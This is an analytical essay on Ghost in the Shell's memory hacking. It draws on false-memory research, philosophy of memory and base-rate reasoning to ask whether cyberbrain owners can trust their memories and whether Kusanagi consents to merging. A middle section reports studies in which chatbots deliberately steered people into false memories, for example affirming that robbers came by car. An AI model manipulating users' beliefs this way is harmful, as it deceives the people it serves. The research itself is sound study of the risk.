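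In Tokyo Weekender's reading of the 2026 version, the lightness has a serious point, because a man who is merely irritated to learn that his daughter was never real must live in a society that habitually shrugs off nightmares. The idea is appealing, but it could turn almost any badly judged joke into social criticism. A simpler explanation, at least for the series, is that he may not feel he has lost very much, if the false marriage was as loveless as With Eyes East says.

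### What the hackers did to him

The deception would have wronged the garbage collector even if he had never discovered it. He believed the marriage and divorce were real and arranged his days around them. The hackers also chose an unhappy story, so the marriage made him miserable well before anyone told him it was false.

Being used as a tool is a separate injury. Togusa briefly suffers the same injury without being deceived, since he knows exactly who has taken over his body. The garbage collector is in far more danger, because the plan requires armed police to come looking for him. He is also used to harm the interpreter, a stranger against whom he has no grievance, real or implanted. Section 9 decides not to charge him, but he still has to live with what he did.

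The garbage collector grieves only once he learns the truth. Although he never had a wife to lose, he had expected to see her again or to get an explanation from her, and in the film he had hoped that his daughter would stop blaming him. Those hopes were real, and he loses them in the interrogation room. Nobody else remembers the people he misses, so nobody can mourn them with him. He can take one small comfort from the truth, which is that no wife ever left him and no daughter ever thought badly of him.

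The garbage collector still has the memories, though he knows they are false. In a milder, everyday case, someone can keep a vivid memory of a childhood event long after a parent has convinced them that it never happened. They can usually leave that single event alone, but the garbage collector has to correct his memories of a whole marriage, and he will have to do it again whenever something reminds him of his supposed wife.

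This is worse in the film, because the garbage collector's earlier memories will never fully return. He spent more than ten years in that flat, and he may now know what he did there only from Ishikawa's records.

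## Whether people with cyberbrains can trust their own minds

The garbage collector was sure he had a wife, and he was wrong. Anyone else in Shirow's Japan who has a cyberbrain might reasonably wonder about their own past. The argument below is a reconstruction of that worry, since no character in the manga sets it out in full:

1. Someone outside a cyberbrain can write memories and perceptions into it.
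2. To the owner, a written memory feels the same as a lived one.
3. So the feel of a memory never proves that the event happened.
4. So nobody with a cyberbrain can trust their memories.

In the story, the garbage collector's case establishes the first claim and strongly supports the second. Real neuroscientists and psychologists have tested weaker versions of both.

### Planting a memory in a mouse and in a student

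The experiment physically closest to ghost-hacking used mice. In *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013) made mice afraid of a box in which nothing bad had ever happened to them. They altered the mice so that cells active during a new experience would be labelled with a light-sensitive protein. These cells were in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, which is essential for remembering events. A drug in the food switched the labelling off, so the team could choose which experience to label.

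Eight mice with the light-sensitive protein explored box A while their active brain cells were labelled. The next day they received foot shocks in box B while light from an optical fibre reactivated the labelled cells. They later froze in fear in box A but not in box C, though they had been shocked in neither. Six control mice without the protein showed no such fear. A second experiment, with 11 mice and control groups of 12 and 9, gave the same result.

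The team joined two real experiences, the mice's visit to box A and the shocks they felt, rather than composing a new memory. A false memory of a marriage would also need a wife, conversations and years of shared life. Later work has the same limit. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a review of this research, lists an experiment in which light brought back adult mice's forgotten memories from infancy, but the mice had lived through the events they remembered.

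Psychologists have mostly used words to create false memories in people. *Current state of ‘lost in the mall’* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025) reviews the best-known method, which Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell published in 1995. They gave each of 24 students three true childhood stories supplied by relatives and one they had invented, about the student getting lost in a shopping mall at about age five. After a written questionnaire and two interviews, about 25% of the students had accepted the invented story as a memory.

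Gillian Murphy and colleagues repeated the study in 2023 with 123 people. Their coders judged that 35% had formed a false memory, usually a partial one. Only 14% said they remembered the event, though another 52% believed it had happened. Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin reanalysed the transcripts and argued that the true rate might be as low as 4%. They found that many people recalled few of the story's main details, and that about half of those with a supposed false memory described something that might really have happened to them. Loftus, Murphy and their colleagues replied that genuine memories also lose details and borrow from other events.

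Even the highest of these figures concerns one frightening afternoon in early childhood, a period adults barely remember. The participants also had good reason to trust the story, which seemed to come from their own families. The garbage collector, by contrast, remembers an adult relationship that he thinks about every day.

### Edited pictures and misleading chatbots

AI has made false suggestions much easier to produce. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024, published in conference proceedings in 2025), Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues showed 200 people 24 photographs for two minutes and then had them play Pac-Man. One group of 50 then saw the same photographs again. The other three groups saw, respectively, AI-edited versions, AI-generated videos of the originals, and AI-generated videos of the edited versions. An edit might change a woman's expression or add a military vehicle.

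Everyone then answered questions about the original photographs. On the 12 pictures the researchers had chosen for editing, people who had seen only the originals gave 2.3 false answers on average. The average was 2.8 for people who had seen videos of the originals, 3.8 for those who had seen edited pictures and 4.6 for those who had seen videos of edited pictures. A label saying that AI had enhanced the images did not prevent the mistakes.

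The most effective treatment therefore added a little over two mistakes in twelve, and the researchers tested people within minutes. One of the pictures showed a stranger's wedding, and misremembering whether she smiled is a much smaller error than falsely remembering a wedding of one's own.

Chatbots can make a suggestion in conversation and then build on the answer. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), a study of simulated witness interviews, a chatbot suggested that robbers had arrived by car, although they had walked. It then told the witness that the mistaken answer was correct and explained why the car was important.

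In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article. Some then read a summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot, either of which could be honest or misleading, and the rest did neither. The misleading chatbot produced significantly more false memories than the misleading summary. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* adds that the misleading versions also made people less confident about what they remembered correctly. But the researchers tested recall straight away, and the false memories were about an article with no personal importance to the readers, not about their own lives.

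### How a false memory feels

Some people have reported effects slightly closer to a simulated experience. Requarth (2026), a neuroscientist writing for *Longreads*, interviewed Andrew Deutsch, who had used OpenAI's now-closed Sora app to make videos of himself. Deutsch repeatedly watched himself climb Mount Rushmore, and weeks later he felt a "twitch of confusion", as if he faintly remembered the climb. Another user, Elena Piech, was most unsettled by videos set in a rough copy of her own apartment. These are anecdotes from two people who work with such technology, and neither came to believe that an invented event had happened.

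Loftus told Requarth that people readily reject an implausible scene, such as a picture of themselves in a Siberian prison. A divorce is plausible for almost anyone, so it was a good choice for the false memory the hackers used in "Junk Jungle".

According to the psychologist Marcia Johnson, whose work Requarth describes, the brain does not mark a memory as real when it stores it. People judge whether a memory is real by how vivid it is, how easily it comes to mind and whether it fits what they already know. True memories usually meet these criteria better, but some false ones meet them well enough to seem real.

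The claim that a written memory feels *the same* as a lived one is therefore too strong for the false memories researchers have produced so far. Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024) report in *Unringing the bell* that the 17 people in Murphy's study who said they remembered the mall gave the memory an average of only 4.4 out of 10 for clarity, sound and similar qualities. Shirow's hackers can presumably make more convincing memories than psychologists can. Still, the third claim requires much less than perfect imitation. If even a few false memories pass for real ones, the feel of a memory doesn't prove that it is real, though it may still be evidence.

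Greene and her colleagues also tested whether people would keep the false memory after learning the truth. After the second interview, they told everyone that the researchers had made the story up. Three days later, 6 of the 101 people who answered a follow-up survey still remembered getting lost, but only 2 of those 6 believed it had happened. Those two may really have got lost as children on some other occasion. The garbage collector likewise keeps his memories after he stops believing them. People can evidently remember something without believing it happened, so they need some other way to decide which memories to trust.

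### Records, other people and hacked senses

The obvious objection to the fourth claim is that Section 9 found out the man's memories were false. In the film, it only had to look at his flat and records. A person with a cyberbrain can check any memory that matters in the same way.

But records and other people's testimony reach the owner through senses that a hacker can also falsify. In the film, the garbage collector was holding the photograph that served as evidence, but it didn't help him until other people looked at it.

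A useful check on a memory has to go through a brain that the same hacker hasn't reached. Section 9 is less able to provide this than it seems, because its members share their sight over open links, and a false image sent to one officer could spread to the rest. A paper file and a neighbour without a cyberbrain would work better together, but the neighbour has to know the facts independently, because people can mistake someone else's false memory for a real one. Drouin and colleagues report that when Murphy's team showed transcripts of the false mall memories to 1,006 people acting as jurors, the readers took them for genuine memories 39% of the time.

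Some memories can't be reliably checked. Requarth and his wife have disagreed for years about whether they once took a yoga class together, and his phone's location history doesn't go back far enough to settle it. Recordings may also become less useful as fakes improve. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), a study of 100 people, found that watching realistic AI videos made viewers less confident in authentic ones.

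A sceptic will say that a hacker could fake the file, the neighbour and everything else. Shirow gave a possible answer in 1998, when Schodt asked him whether foreign travel was still necessary in a virtual age. Shirow, who had never been abroad, thought it was, because someone has to program a virtual world, so "nothing in it's totally unpredictable". He added that making a perfect copy of nature would require understanding nature completely. By that reasoning, a person who keeps meeting the unexpected is probably living in the real world.

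It is a sensible point about how hard it is to fake a world, but it doesn't work well as a test. The test depends on the victim being surprised, and even a simple fake can surprise someone who didn't write it. Programs can also surprise their makers. The Game of Life, Shirow's own model for his fictional universe, produces patterns that its player may not foresee, and the Foreign Ministry didn't expect the Puppeteer to ask for asylum. A false memory also needs far less detail than a world, because its owner can't walk around in it looking for gaps.

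### Russell's five-minute world

Bertrand Russell described a much larger deception in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921). He pointed out that remembering happens entirely in the present, so it is logically possible that the world began five minutes ago, with people who "remembered" a past that never existed. He didn't think this was likely, but used the possibility to analyse what happens when people remember.

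*On remembering an unreal past* (1966) replies that memories of an event and records of it cannot both exist if the event never took place. Even if that answers Russell, it is little help in Shirow's Japan, where a hacker can plant a memory and forge a marriage certificate that look exactly like a real memory and a record supporting it. If a forged certificate doesn't count as a record, the victim still has to find out whether the certificate is genuine.

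Hasan's more practical defence, in *The Reliability of Memory*, is that people keep having the experiences their memories lead them to expect, and the best explanation is that those memories are reliable. Someone who remembers where the spoons are opens the drawer and finds spoons. In the film, the garbage collector's memories of a family should have failed this test every time he came home to his flat, but he believed they were separated, which explained their absence.

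Russell's doubt has no cause and applies to everyone equally, and no discovery could remove it. Ghost-hacking is a crime that people with equipment and motives commit against a limited number of victims, so the police could try to estimate how often it happens, and a person could ask whether they are a likely target.

### What a warning sign is worth

A cyberbrain may show a frightening sign of hacking and still probably not have been hacked. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that hackers have altered 1 cyberbrain in 10,000, and that a warning sign, such as a gap in the brain's access log, appears in 90% of hacked brains and 1% of the others. Fewer than 1 in 100 brains with the sign would then have been hacked, because unhacked brains are so much more common.

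In a population of one million, 100 people have hacked brains, and 90 of them show the sign. Of the remaining 999,900, 1% also show it, which is 9,999 people. The chance that someone with the sign has a hacked brain is therefore

90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%.

The sign raises the chance that a person has been hacked about 90 times, but more than 99% of the people who show it have not been hacked. A second, independent sign that was just as accurate would raise the chance to about 45%.

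How often hackers target people in a given job matters as much as the sign of hacking itself. If they hack 1 in 100 interpreters who work at secret meetings, an interpreter who shows a single sign has a 48% chance of having a hacked brain. She should cancel the meeting, whereas a shopkeeper with the same sign, who is less likely to have been hacked, might just book a check-up.

The calculation could be wrong. The police count only the hacks they discover, so the real rate may be higher than 1 in 10,000, and a good hacker would try to remove the warning sign or make the owner misread it. But neither problem supports the claim that nobody with a cyberbrain can trust their memories. A small chance of error doesn't justify distrusting every memory, but it does give people a reason to check the ones that matter most, especially when someone else would profit from a false one.

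### Kusanagi as a person or a product

Kusanagi has more cause for doubt than most people. Kapron describes a scene in the manga's chapter on the making of a cyborg where Kusanagi tells a friend, also a full cyborg, that she fears she may not really be human. She is afraid that someone will announce the recall of a defective product and take her away.

The fear has some basis. Kusanagi's superiors gave her a popular mass-produced body so that nobody would think of robbing her for the military equipment inside. In "Robot Rondo", a man who collects android dolls mistakes her for a robot and dismisses her as "too mechanical". When a cyborg in Section 9 dies, the remains go back to the laboratory that built them rather than to a grave.

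A scan could show that Kusanagi has an organic brain, but not that she lived the childhood she remembers. Outside records helped in the garbage collector's case partly because Section 9 had no reason to lie about his marriage. Kusanagi's employer owns her body and presumably keeps many of her records, so she would need evidence from someone outside the government.

Kusanagi's fear of a recall doesn't depend on whether her memories are real. If someone had invented her childhood, she would still be thinking and afraid, and it would still be wrong to haul her off as faulty equipment. Real memories wouldn't protect her either, because the government could still take back her body.

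Memory is much more important to Kusanagi's identity in the 1995 film. With Eyes East traces her crisis in the film to the Puppet Master's power to insert false memories, which makes her question her own. It finds no such starting point for her in the 2026 television series. The film's Puppet Master also argues that memory makes each human an individual. The psychologist Dan McAdams, whom Requarth interviewed about real people, similarly holds that people build their identities from memories of their own lives.

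In the 1690s, John Locke gave the classic version of this view, arguing that a person's identity reaches as far back as their consciousness of past actions. He recognized that someone might seem to remember doing something they never did, but he relied on the goodness of God to prevent it. Shirow's characters can't count on that protection. If apparent memories were enough to settle identity, the garbage collector would be the same person as a husband who never existed. Only genuine memories could settle it, and nobody can tell which memories are genuine by memory alone.

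### Whether Kusanagi can consent to the merger

After diving into the Puppeteer, Kusanagi finds it inside her own brain. It asks to merge with her, and she agrees. The doubt in this case is about whether she really wants to, which she can't check in a register. The Puppeteer has repeatedly got people to act for it, and its victims can act willingly, as the garbage collector did.

The invented rate of 1 in 10,000 is no reassurance here, because Kusanagi already knows there is an intruder. The fact that the Puppeteer asks counts slightly in its favour, since a hacker who had already taken control of her would have less need to ask. But a hacker who wanted her to feel free might stage this same conversation, and then her memory of thinking it over would be worthless as evidence.

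Kusanagi can at least examine the Puppeteer's reasons for wanting to merge with her. Anyone can judge its argument against copying itself, for example, without trusting it. She would find it much harder to judge whether that argument is a good enough reason to stop existing as a separate person, because the answer depends on her values, which a ghost-hacker would change.

A cautious doctor would want an outside examination and a delay before accepting consent like this, particularly for something irreversible. If the merged being later said it was satisfied, that would not show the consent was sound, since the merger itself might have produced the satisfaction.

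With Eyes East is more confident about the film, arguing that Kusanagi merges "because it makes sense to her" and so achieves a self of her own. That is a fair reading of her story, but a hacker could also make a plan seem sensible to someone. The encounter could have changed her mind honestly, as a good argument does. Still, the fact that merging makes sense to her isn't enough to show that she consented freely.
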